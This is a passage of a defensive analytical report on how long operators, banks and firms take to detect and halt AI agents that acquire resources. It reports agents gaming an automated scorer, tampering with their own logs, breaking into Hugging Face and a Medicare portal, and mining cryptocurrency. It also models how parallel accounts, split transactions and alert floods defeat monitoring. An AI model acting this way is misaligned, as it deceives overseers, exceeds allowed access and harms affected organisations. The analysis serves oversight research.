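Some of the secrets that the agents read were credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. This matters because the argument for audit trails assumes that an agent can't prevent or erase its records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behavior between 7 and 13 July at OpenAI's request. The groups found that the agents had put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions.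 The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the problems, and they wanted the automated scorer to accept those answers as honest work. By METR and Redwood's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, not a security team, and they failed to hide what had happened. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Still, an agent's own account of its work could have misled a reviewer who relied on it, so an operator needs some records that the agent can't edit.

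### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner than OpenAI, although it knew far less about the agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security records, and a combination of such signals exposed the attack. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruders' access ended on 13 July, after about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to recognise its own role.

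The difference probably comes partly from what each company was looking for. Any stranger in Hugging Face's production systems was a problem, but OpenAI had told its agents to carry out attacks, so similar behaviour had an innocent explanation. An operator may have the most complete logs and still be the slowest to suspect its own agent.

Even two and a half days was too long to protect everything, because the agents had copied a private dataset by the evening of 12 July and internal source code early the next morning. The breach ran from a Saturday to a Monday, much like Schwartau's example of an alert that waits 64 hours over a weekend. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

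The full account took longer. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks those actions down by day.

| Date | Actions recovered | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28 UTC) | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
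| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July (until 14:14 UTC) | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

At five seconds per entry, one person would need about 24 hours, or three working days, to read the list once. Most of the entries would also have been misleading, because most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). An alarm triggered only by damage would have missed the agent's destructive cloud commands, because the agent ran them only as simulations, which show what a command would do without carrying it out.

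Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A company that discovers this filter problem during an attack loses time, which adds to D or R.

Much of the reconstruction also relied on records that Hugging Face didn't have at the start. The agents had been working from a machine elsewhere on the internet, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. The reconstruction is detailed, but it could not have helped anyone stop the attack on the first day.

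### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI case shows how long a record can go unread when nothing triggers an alert. On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got past blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

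Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, places the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. If the agent finished within an hour or so, even a daily review of its log would have come too late to stop it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reviewed earlier activity and found this one, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without the attack on Hugging Face, the record might have stayed unread for much longer.

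The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will examine why the government's systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

After OpenAI recognised what had happened, the news still took weeks to reach anyone who could act on it in Australia:

| Date | Event | Days since OpenAI documented the incident |
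|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident | 0 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 30 |
| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the flaw is real | 33 |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber security authorities | 34 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 41 |

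OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which, according to a government minister, also attracts hoaxes. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and the technical checks began after the weekend.

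OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access, so the delay may have done little harm. If the agent had still been using the server, the operator could have stopped it without Australia's help, but only Services Australia could fix the flaw. When an agent leaves something behind in another organisation's systems, R depends on how quickly the operator contacts that organisation and whether anyone there is expecting the message.

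### Other AI companies' tests

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July 2026 involved three organisations and tests dating back to April. At least 91 days therefore passed between the earliest of those tests and the announcement. Anthropic may have recognised the problem well before announcing it, so this figure does not measure D. The timing suggests that one company's incident led others to recheck records they already had.

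### Alibaba's training run

The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency is the closest known match to resource acquisition, because mining turns computing power into money. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that a firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers early one morning. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

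The team treated it as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring in different training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic always occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and its logs showed that it had started the relevant steps itself.

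The firewall's record of the traffic did not show that an AI was responsible. The agent's log contained the commands, but nothing in it had prompted anyone to read it. The detection lag had therefore only begun when the alert came. As at OpenAI in June, the staff involved saw a real warning and attributed it to a familiar cause.

*Let It Flow* gives no dates, so the lag could have been days or weeks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training. Neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' questions, and the published details come from the team itself. The researchers say the mining diverted processors from training and raised their costs. A monitor that compared the computing power each run used with what its task needed might have detected the diversion,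 whoever was responsible.

### Comparing the lags

A dash marks a date that is missing from the accounts above.

| Case | First action | First signal to a person | Recognition | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, at OpenAI | 20 April (file written); forbidden internet access by 26 May | About 26 May; first alert 27 June | 20 July | From 19 July; last model copy 29 July |
| Hugging Face incident, at Hugging Face | 11 July | — | By 13 July | 13 July |
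| Medicare portal | 18 June | — | By 12 August | — |
| Anthropic's tests | April | — | — (public on 30 July) | — |
| Alibaba's training run | — | Firewall alert, undated | After repeated alerts, undated | — |

In the two OpenAI cases, the agents had obtained the data before the company recognised what they had done. Hugging Face cut the intruders off, but only after they had copied some of what they wanted. The record behind the June alert came closest to preventing harm, and OpenAI had both the information and the authority to act on it.

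In the shop's invented schedule, the chance of a halt would be 48% whether D + R were two and a half days, as at Hugging Face, or nine days. The chance would be zero at 55 days, which is how long OpenAI took to get from the observation in May to recognition in July. The Medicare access also went undiscovered for 55 days.

These figures may not apply directly to an agent like the shop's. Apart from the mining at Alibaba, the agents took access, credentials and data, not money. A log of network activity is also little help in estimating how quickly anyone would notice a hidden sales account or a hired worker.

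Nearly everything also happened in tests or training, where agents had fewer safeguards and unusually long to work on very hard problems. OpenAI found that when it gave agents the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise its systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that such behaviour would be much rarer in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how soon anyone would notice it. Monitoring might be better there, since before the incident OpenAI had focused its reviews of agents' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests.

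The agents also faced few steps that required a person. At Hugging Face they used credentials that people had accidentally left in public, and they obtained data from the production systems less than 19 hours after finding 14 of these. On 26 May some agents requested access to two restricted datasets, which an owner may have to approve by hand, but agents that find a working credential don't need to wait for an answer. None of these cases involved a slow supplier or courier between the first alert and the final step, and the clearest example of a person stopping an agent is still the software maintainer who rejected its code. The operator of a shop agent that had to wait ten days for a delivery would have more time than OpenAI had after 8 July, when over a thousand agents were sharing what they found.

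Finally, like the figures on human fraud, the table leaves out undiscovered cases, some of which may never come to light, so the typical lag is probably longer than the one seen here. The Medicare record was 55 days old when OpenAI found it, well within the six months for which the AI Act will require high-risk systems' logs to be kept. If a company deletes its logs after six months, the record of an agent opening a hidden account in January could be gone by August, even though the account still existed.

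## When do speed and parallel work leave too little time?

So far the shop's agent has worked on one step at a time, using one account. But an agent can finish some steps in seconds that would take a person days, and it can run several streams of acquisition, or lanes, at once, either by itself or through copies. Faster steps and extra lanes both shorten P, the time an agent still needs when a record appears. If enough agents behave this way, they may also trigger more alerts than reviewers can handle, which lengthens D, the time until somebody recognises what a record shows. A halt requires P > D + R, so all three effects make it harder to achieve, though not equally.

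### Payments that arrive within ten seconds

Banks generally used to collect payment orders in batches and send them for processing at set times, which delayed transfers whether or not they looked suspicious. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) removes that delay for instant transfers in euros. The recipient's bank must make the money available within 10 seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour on any day of the year. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such payments since 9 October 2025, and those in other EU countries generally have until July 2027.

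No analyst can review a payment in 10 seconds. According to the regulation's preamble, when banks compared every payment with sanctions lists, their software flagged a very large number, most of them wrongly, and banks rejected the flagged instant payments because nobody could check them in time. To enforce EU asset freezes, banks now check their customers at least once a day instead of checking each payment. Banks can still take other measures against money laundering, so their software could refuse one of the agent's transfers. If it doesn't, a person will see the record only after the money has arrived.

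Customers who can send ordinary transfers in a batch can do the same with instant ones, so a single instruction could pay a hundred accounts. Banks must also offer to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before the customer authorises a payment. This check catches payments to the wrong person, but it wouldn't catch an AI agent paying a freelancer who gave her real name.

Instant payments matter most when reviewers are away. In Schwartau's example, an alert can wait 64 hours over a weekend. At 10 seconds per transfer, the same money could be transferred 23,040 times before the office reopens.

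Payments between programs can be even faster. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard written by Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. An agent can set money aside once and then pay for each use of a service with a signed voucher, almost without delay. The vouchers don't go on the blockchain, so the public ledger would probably show the first deposit and the final settlement but not each purchase. Most of the other standards in the survey were drafts or early deployments in early 2026.

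The survey also describes agents that spend freely within a policy while people review their spending periodically. If reviews happen every 30 days, a payment record waits 15 days on average before anyone looks at it, no matter how fast the payment was.

### How quickly do thieves move stolen cryptocurrency?

An acquisition can be slow even when a payment within it is fast. Cryptocurrency thefts provide real timings for longer sequences of transfers, because public ledgers record when each transfer took place and thieves have an obvious reason to hurry.

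*A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) examined payments to criminals who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some groups offer ransomware as a service, in which developers supply the software to other criminals. Payments to these groups typically left the receiving address within minutes or hours.

In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026), Fu, Zheng and colleagues traced 27 thefts from 2020 to 2025 in which about $1.1 billion went into mixers, services that pool deposits so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. For comparison, they also traced other people's use of mixers on the same days.

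| Stage | Median for stolen funds | Median for other users |
|---|---|---|
| From the source to the mixer | 10.5 days | 2.8 hours |
| From the mixer to the first exchange or other service | 6.7 days | 2 hours |

The mixing itself went quickly. When the researchers put each theft's deposits and withdrawals in order, 85.5% of the gaps between a deposit and a neighbouring withdrawal were within a day. These gaps don't show how long any particular sum stayed in the mixer, because the mixer hides that. The 27 cases lasted between 13 days and almost three years from start to finish, with a median of 290 days.

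The thieves could evidently have moved faster, since other users needed only hours. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) found that launderers used and abandoned many accounts very quickly, but some careful thieves waited for attention to fade. For example, the person who robbed the Coinrail exchange in 2018 left the money alone until 2020.

Thieves choose to wait because everyone knows about the theft and investigators are watching the money. That delay is not human latency, and an agent might not choose it. The shop's agent earned its money by selling shirts and nobody is looking for it, so it resembles the other users more than the thieves. A few hours is therefore probably the better guide to what the technology allows.

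The 27 cases also leave out thieves who never used a mixer. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 thefts. The company sells tracing software, so it has an interest in making the problem look urgent. The report puts the average time to the first movement of funds at about 17 hours and the fastest at 2 seconds. Funds took about 5.2 days on average to reach a first exchange or mixer. In roughly 76% of the thefts, money had moved before the public knew.

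### Splitting the work into lanes

An agent can do each step faster and can also do many steps at the same time. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defence and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute, considers how AI might change sanctions evasion. The people who run evasion networks can handle only so much paperwork, and their mistakes often give them away. Arnold expects AI to lift much of that limit, letting the same schemes run faster and on a larger scale. He bases this forecast mainly on interviews and official reports, not measurements. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, has a similar concern. In PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime* (2026), its chief executive says that technology is in some cases automating laundering techniques that people used to do by hand.

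To see what lanes do to the time available, suppose the shop's agent wants a $12,000 computer. One hidden shop earns it $100 a day, so it needs 120 days of trading. It could instead open 12 hidden shops and trade for 10 days. Either way the work, W, is 120 lane-days. Once it has the money, it orders the computer, and a courier takes 5 days to deliver it. The delivery is the human-mediated step, and its length is h. With n lanes, the whole acquisition takes

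h + W/n

or 125 days with one shop and 15 days with twelve.

Suppose also that each shop raises an average of λ = 0.01 alerts a day, or one every 100 days. The expected number of alerts is λ × n × W/n = λW = 1.2 with one shop or twelve, because twelve shops raise alerts twelve times as often but trade for a twelfth of the time. The audit trail is also equally long in both cases.

The alerts differ in how much time they leave. An alert raised t days after trading begins leaves h + W/n − t days. It is usable only if that is more than D + R, so it must come within the first W/n − (D + R − h) days. Multiplying this period by n lanes and by λ gives the expected number of usable alerts when D + R is longer than h:

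λ(W − n(D + R − h))

If the result is negative, the expected number of usable alerts is zero. If alerts occur at random and independently, the chance of at least one usable alert is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number. The table assumes that D + R is 10 days.

| Lanes | Days until the agent has the computer | Expected alerts | Expected usable alerts | Chance of a usable alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
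| 1 | 125 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 68% |
| 6 | 25 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 59% |
| 12 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 20 | 11 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 24 | 10 | 1.2 | 0 | 0% |

An investigator who looks back a year later will find as many alerts with 24 lanes as with one, but with 24 lanes every alert will have come too late. Even a usable alert doesn't guarantee a halt. OpenAI's staff had one in June 2026 and let the test continue.

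The window closes once n reaches W/(D + R − h), which is 24 here. The alert rate λ does not affect this threshold, so more sensitive monitoring helps only when n is below it. Doubling λ to 0.02 raises the chance from 45% to 70% with 12 lanes, but the chance remains zero with 24.

Faster trading has the same effect as extra lanes. If each shop works six times as fast and each sale leaves the same records as before, four shops finish as soon as 24 ordinary ones and leave just as little time. Shortening the delivery instead reduces the time left after every alert by the same amount. If the courier takes one day instead of five, the chance with twelve lanes falls from 45% to 11%, and it reaches zero at 14 lanes.

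If h is at least D + R, however, adding lanes can't leave too little time to respond. Suppose delivery takes 10 days. A thousand shops could raise the money in about three hours, but the agent would still have to wait 10 days for the courier. Every alert raised during the trading would leave enough time, so the chance of a usable alert would be 70% for any number of lanes.

### Why the slow step must come last

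As in the shop's original schedule, a delay helps only if it comes after a record that monitors can act on. Suppose the 5-day wait is for an identity check before the shops can open, and the agent can get the computer as soon as it has the money. With twelve lanes, an alert then leaves at most 10 days, which is too short for any alert to be usable, so the chance falls from 45% to zero.

A delay at the end gives the monitors more time only if the agent cannot start it until the lanes have finished. If a dealer sells the computer on credit, the courier can deliver it while the shops are still earning the money. With twelve lanes, everything is then finished on day 10 instead of day 15, and again no alert leaves the monitors enough time.

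A theft in March 2024 shows how effective such a delay can be. The thieves were probably North Korean IT workers, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), through which 11 countries track violations of UN sanctions on North Korea. They took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables and within two minutes were trying to move it to another blockchain. The official transfer service had no limit on the amount but made users wait 14 days. Independent services were faster but limited each transfer to 3 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, so moving the whole sum that way would have taken about 5,800 transfers.

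The thieves managed to cash out only $6,220. They returned the rest the next day, after talks with the creator of the blockchain the game ran on. They couldn't have started the 14-day withdrawal wait earlier, because they had to steal the money first. Working in parallel might not have helped with the small transfers either, because the limits depended on how much money the services had available.

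MSMT also thinks the thieves had prepared poorly for this stage. A better prepared thief, or an agent that had read the rules first, might have chosen a target whose money was easier to move afterward. In April 2026 thieves took roughly $300 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency finance service. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports, citing the security firm Cyvers, that about $175 million had moved into two new wallets. The thieves were then sending it through services that hide its trail, while parts of the industry tried to block it.

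### Can one alert expose every lane?

The 45% figure for twelve lanes assumes that a usable alert about one shop stops all twelve. If the shops have nothing visible in common, the bank that gets the alert will close only that shop's account, and the other eleven can make up the lost work in less than a day.

Links between lanes, such as a shared name, device, delivery address or account that supplied the first deposit, therefore matter a great deal. The next table again assumes twelve lanes and a D + R of 10 days. It also assumes that an alert stops every lane linked to the one that triggered it.

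| Links between the lanes | Chance that an alert stops at least one lane | Average share of lanes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve linked | 45% | 45% |
| Three separate groups of four | 45% | 18% |
| No links | 45% | 5% |

In the thefts that Fu and colleagues studied, links between addresses were common over short periods. On average, 90.1% of the addresses that paid into a mixer shared a sender with another such address in the same case. A third of a case's deposits fell in its busiest hour. The links weakened over longer periods, and in a typical case about two thirds of the pairs of active hours had no deposit address in common. An investigator who found one address could often find others used around the same time, but would struggle to trace the rest of the case from them.

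Investigators sometimes use simple tests to trace money through a mixer, such as looking for an address that both pays in and takes money out, or for a direct payment between a depositing address and a withdrawing one. Fu and colleagues tried three such tests, and the best found anything in only 4 of the 27 cases. Lists of known criminal addresses also missed a lot. One mixer checks deposits against such lists, but 28 of the 37 addresses that thieves used to pay into it had no flagged deposits.

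Software can look for subtler similarities. The researchers trained a program to recognise laundering and group transactions that seem to belong to the same theft. When they tested it on thefts it had not seen in training, about 96% of the transactions it flagged were laundering, and its ten largest groups covered, on average, 96% of each theft's transactions. When they ran it on data from January 2026, it found four incidents involving more than $15 million. These are good results, but they come from past transactions and from thefts that investigators had documented. An agent's lanes might look different, and the results don't show how early in a theft the program would have flagged it.

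The agent's need for human names may help investigators. To open twelve bank accounts, it must either use one person's name for all of them, which links the accounts, or find twelve people, which takes time and lets more people learn about the plan. Arnold notes that investigators often find the real owner of a network of companies through shared addresses, directors or service providers, and he worries that AI could invent enough convincing identities to remove these links. How well that works depends on how well the bank's identity check detects invented people.

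The final step can also link the shops, because twelve shops that pay for one computer have to send their money to one dealer, directly or through other accounts, and the computer goes to one address. An investigator who begins with any shop can follow the payments to the order. But by then the delivery is under way, and each bank she has to contact adds to R. If tracing the links takes three extra days, D + R rises from 10 to 13 days and the chance with twelve lanes falls from 45% to 21%.

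### Smaller transactions and the cost of starting a lane

Splitting the work also makes each lane less conspicuous. One shop takes in $12,000 over four months, while each of twelve shops takes in $1,000 in ten days, which few analysts would find unusual. A US bank can count the shops' takings together towards its $5,000 reporting threshold only if it knows the shops are related. If smaller sums halve the alert rate to 0.005, the chance of a usable alert with twelve lanes falls from 45% to 26%.

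The alert rate could also rise, because twelve new shops that open on the same morning with similar web pages might attract more attention than one shop would. Arnold expects AI to vary the amounts and timing of payments to make them look less suspicious to monitoring software. He also expects some transfers to be so numerous and fast that nobody can freeze the money in time. The Ethereum thefts only partly fit his expectations, because the thieves kept their addresses separate but still made a third of their deposits in one hour.

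Starting a lane also takes effort. If each shop needs two days of preparation, and raises alerts at the same rate during those days, twelve lanes give a 57% chance of a usable alert instead of 45%, and the window closes at 40 lanes instead of 24. But lanes that share what they learn can shorten one another's work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did through their message board.

### Asking many people at once

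Some waits are long only because the agent is waiting for a particular person. It can shorten these by asking several people and taking the first reply.

Suppose the time a freelancer takes to reply follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, so the chance of a reply in the next hour is the same however long the agent has already waited. The chance that one freelancer has not replied after t days is e^(−t/μ). If n freelancers decide independently, the chance that none has replied is e^(−nt/μ), so the time to the first reply is also exponentially distributed, with mean μ/n. If each freelancer takes 10 days on average, the first of ten will reply after one day on average.

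In the shop's original schedule, hiring took 10 days. If it takes one day, the agent finishes on day 21 instead of day 30. With D + R at 12 days, the record of the server rental then comes too late to stop the agent before it finishes, and the chance of a halt falls from 35% to 28%.

Each extra request also leaves a record and goes to someone who might report it. If each of the ten requests has an independent 5% chance of leading to detection, the chance of detection from the hiring step doubles from 20% to 40%. If D + R is 8 days, there is still enough time to act on these records, and the chance of a halt rises from 48% to 61%. Asking many people therefore helps the agent if the response is slow but can hurt it if the response is quick.

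People may rarely report a message they ignore. According to MSMT, a group of North Korean hackers posed as recruiters in 2024 and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries. Three of the companies they got into suffered major losses. Some of the people they approached may well have been suspicious, but that did not protect the companies whose employees went along with the fake recruiters. Arnold describes Iranian buyers who sent dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers while claiming to be in countries that sanctions don't cover.

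Repeated requests also make it more likely that some firm will accept a false application. If each of 20 firms would spot one 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one firm accepts it is 88%. The chance would be lower if the firms shared information about rejected applicants, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

Speed and parallel work don't shorten a wait with a fixed length. If a law made every bank wait 10 days before opening a business account, an agent that applied to 20 banks at once could have 20 accounts on day 10, but none before then. The same goes for the 14-day withdrawal period in the Munchables case. Physical waits are mostly fixed too. An agent that orders a computer from five dealers might get it from the nearest one, but a lorry still has to deliver it. Asking more people also does little if they are all asleep or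 have the same day off.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

The calculations so far use the same D for every alert. If alerts arrive faster than reviewers can deal with them, D grows every week.

PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* gives the example of a team of analysts that might investigate roughly 1,000 alerts a week while its systems raise several thousand. These figures illustrate how a queue builds up but are not evidence of how common such queues are. The article relies on an interview with an executive whose company sells software to clear them.

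If a bank's systems raise 3,000 alerts a week and its analysts can handle 1,000, the queue grows by 2,000 a week. After four weeks it holds 8,000 alerts. If the analysts take alerts in order of arrival, a new one will then wait eight weeks before anyone opens it.

In the example with the $12,000 computer, adding an eight-week queue to D raises D + R from 10 days to 66. The chance of a usable alert falls from 68% to 45% with one lane, and to zero with two. Without the queue, the chance is still about 45% with twelve lanes.

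Even a new queue can delay alerts for too long. Suppose the queue starts to build up on the day the shop's agent opens its first account. At these rates, an alert waits twice as long as the queue has existed. An alert about the payments on day 7 would wait until day 21, leaving 9 days to investigate it and close the account before the equipment arrives on day 30. An alert about the hiring on day 20 would wait until day 60, which is 30 days after the equipment arrives.

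A single agent is unlikely to cause such a queue. An agent running twelve lanes raises about 1.2 alerts in 15 days, so adding 2,000 alerts a week would take about 3,600 such agents, all dealing with the same bank. False alarms about honest customers who use agents are a more likely source. Forged documents could be another, since Arnold warns that AI can produce enough of them to overwhelm checks that people still do largely by hand. Even if nobody could read all the alerts, the bank could at least see from a sudden tripling that something had changed.

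How long an alert waits depends as much on the order in which analysts work as on the length of the queue. If software puts the most serious alerts first, an alert about a large theft may not wait. Because the shop's takings are modest, its alerts would probably be near the back, and they could stay there as long as more serious ones kept arriving.

The table compares the effect of a queue with response times from the earlier cases. It uses the same 120 lane-days of work, 5-day delivery and alert rate of 0.01, with the assumption that one alert is enough to stop every lane.

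| Response | D + R | Lanes that close the window | Chance of a usable alert with 12 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as Hugging Face cut off its intruders | 2.5 days | No number is enough | 70% |
| Bank recognises the problem in 5 days and acts in 1 | 6 days | 120 | 66% |
| The example above | 10 days | 24 | 45% |
| US bank report, if the investigator and court take no time | 37 days | 4 | 0% |
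| The example above, with an eight-week queue | 66 days | 2 | 0% |

An agent that needs only four online shops running in parallel to finish before a bank report doesn't have to be especially capable, because an ordinary dishonest trader could run four. If the bank acts within six days, the agent needs 120 shops, each with an account in somebody's name, to finish in time.

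## What would keep enough time to respond, and at what cost?

Defenders can halt the agent only if P > D + R. To meet this condition, they can make the agent's remaining steps take longer, recognise the problem sooner, or respond to it faster. Each of these costs money or causes inconvenience, and honest customers bear much of the burden.

### Holding a suspicious payment

Instant payments removed a delay that used to apply to everyone, but banks can still delay payments they suspect. British banks have had a specific legal power to do this since 30 October 2024. They normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets a bank hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by the normal deadline.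 An order received on a Monday could wait until Friday, and one received on a Friday until the following Thursday.

The bank may use this time only to contact the customer or someone else who can help it decide. It must tell the customer why the payment is late and cover any charges or interest the delay causes. According to FIN's *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*, the bank's suspicion needs an objective factual basis. The regulator, the FCA, says the law does not require banks to delay payments.

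The limit was still an additional 72 hours in June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. It could change, because the Treasury is reviewing payments law. The *Payments Forward Plan* (2026) schedules the consultation response for the last quarter of the year.

The power is poorly suited to AI agents. It covers payments the customer has authorised, and the suspected fraud must come from "a person other than the payer". The usual case is a scam in which a criminal talks someone into sending money. It isn't clear that the power covers an agent that spends its operator's money on its own initiative. The notice is also a weakness, because if the shop's agent reads the company's email, it will receive the bank's questions and can send back plausible answers. A hold gives the bank time to reach the owner, but the bank has to use a phone number the agent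 doesn't control.

There is little evidence on how well the power works. The Treasury says it collects no data on it. When the FCA consulted on its guidance, many respondents asked how it would evaluate and monitor the new power.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied a different rule, which since October 2024 has required banks to reimburse many victims of these scams. The value of the scams was about 21% lower in the following year than in 2023. Frontier Economics' slides on the same work, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), list the payment-delay law as out of scope. That law and the reimbursement rule took effect in the same month, so we can't tell how much the holds contributed to the fall. One firm told the evaluators that after it introduced holds for riskier payments, its losses were about half what it had forecast,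 but it had also introduced new detection software and clearer warnings.

### Does it matter where the hold comes?

The agent that runs 24 hidden shops to earn $12,000 for a computer trades for 5 days, then waits another 5 for the courier. If D + R is 10 days, every alert comes too late.

Suppose a new rule makes the agent wait 11 days before its shops can open. The agent finishes on day 21 instead of day 10, but the shops raise no alerts while they are closed, and each later alert leaves as much time to respond as before. If the 11-day wait applies to the payment to the dealer instead, the agent also finishes on day 21, but every alert from the shops leaves at least 16 days to respond, which is the wait plus the delivery time.

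The table also shows what happens if the agent spends the money on rented servers, which need no delivery. It again assumes one usable alert is enough to stop all the shops.

| Hold | Chance of a usable alert: computer | Chance of a usable alert: servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 11 days before the shops open | 0% | 0% |
| 4 days on the final payment | 62% | 0% |
| 11 days on the final payment | 70% | 70% |

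The British limit on a hold is roughly four days. That is long enough to help with the computer, because the courier adds five more days. With servers, the hold alone would have to last 10 days to make every alert usable. No hold can raise the chance above 70%, because the shops never raise an alert in the other 30% of cases.

These figures assume that the bank holds the final payment. If each of the 24 shops paid the dealer $500, a bank that held only payments above $1,000 would hold none of them.

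### Limits on new customers

An initial waiting period can work if it lets a new account receive money but not send it. If each shop's account couldn't pay anyone for its first 15 days, the 5 days of trading would fall within that period, and every alert would again be usable. The agent could get around this by opening the accounts early and leaving them idle, or by borrowing a freelancer's old account.

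Real waiting periods tend to be much shorter. In Singapore, a bank customer who activates a new digital token, the part of a banking app that approves payments, must wait at least 12 hours before using it for high-risk actions. The wait gives a victim time to notice that someone else has set up a token. It would help against an AI agent only if the bank and the operator could respond within hours.

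Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google limit how many GPUs a new customer can rent, and a customer who wants more has to request a higher limit. The request creates a record before the customer gets the extra GPUs, and someone at the provider can ask what they are for.

Suppose a provider allows one GPU in the first month and doubles the limit every month after that. A customer would need six months to reach 64 GPUs, the low end of the earlier guess at what one copy of a large future model might need. With 64 accounts, though, an agent could have 64 GPUs on the first day. The limit therefore has to apply to each verified customer across all their accounts, and ideally across providers too. Even then, the limit would not slow the shop's agent, which needs only one server. There is little public evidence on how often providers refuse a request or how long they take to decide.

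### Putting scattered records together

Recognition is slow partly because each firm sees only its own records. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July, they found that the same account at a third company appeared in both investigations, which neither firm could have discovered alone.

Many British payment providers already share account and transaction data through consortia, according to the FCA and PSR's *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. If these systems could show that twelve hidden shops were linked, one alert could stop all of them.

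Progress has been uneven, and the firms that Frontier Economics interviewed gave three reasons: a shared system is worth little until most firms have joined, small firms pay more relative to what they gain, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. Victims' banks have recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims since the reimbursement rule began. A system for banks would also leave out the marketplace, the courier and the server provider.

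### Naming a responsible person

The bank's biggest problem in the shop example is that it doesn't know what the owner told the agent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, proposes infrastructure that would help. A person or institution would remain legally responsible for the agent, which would act under a mandate that sets out what it may do. "Know Your Agent" checks would link the agent to that person or institution, and each transaction would leave evidence of who authorised it.

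Suppose the owner registered a mandate with her bank: "$500 in total, no new accounts". The bank's software could refuse any payment that took the total above $500, and a second bank could see that the agent had no permission to apply for an account. A breach that currently looks like ordinary business would become visible, so D would fall from days to seconds.

Gong's argument is conceptual, with no measured effect, and it faces two practical problems. First, an agent may rely on a model from one company, a wallet from another and data from a third, and someone has to establish that each step in this chain of delegation stayed within the mandate. Second, an agent could avoid these checks by using decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain replace banks and brokers. Gong expects agents to experiment there first.

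### AI-assisted investigation

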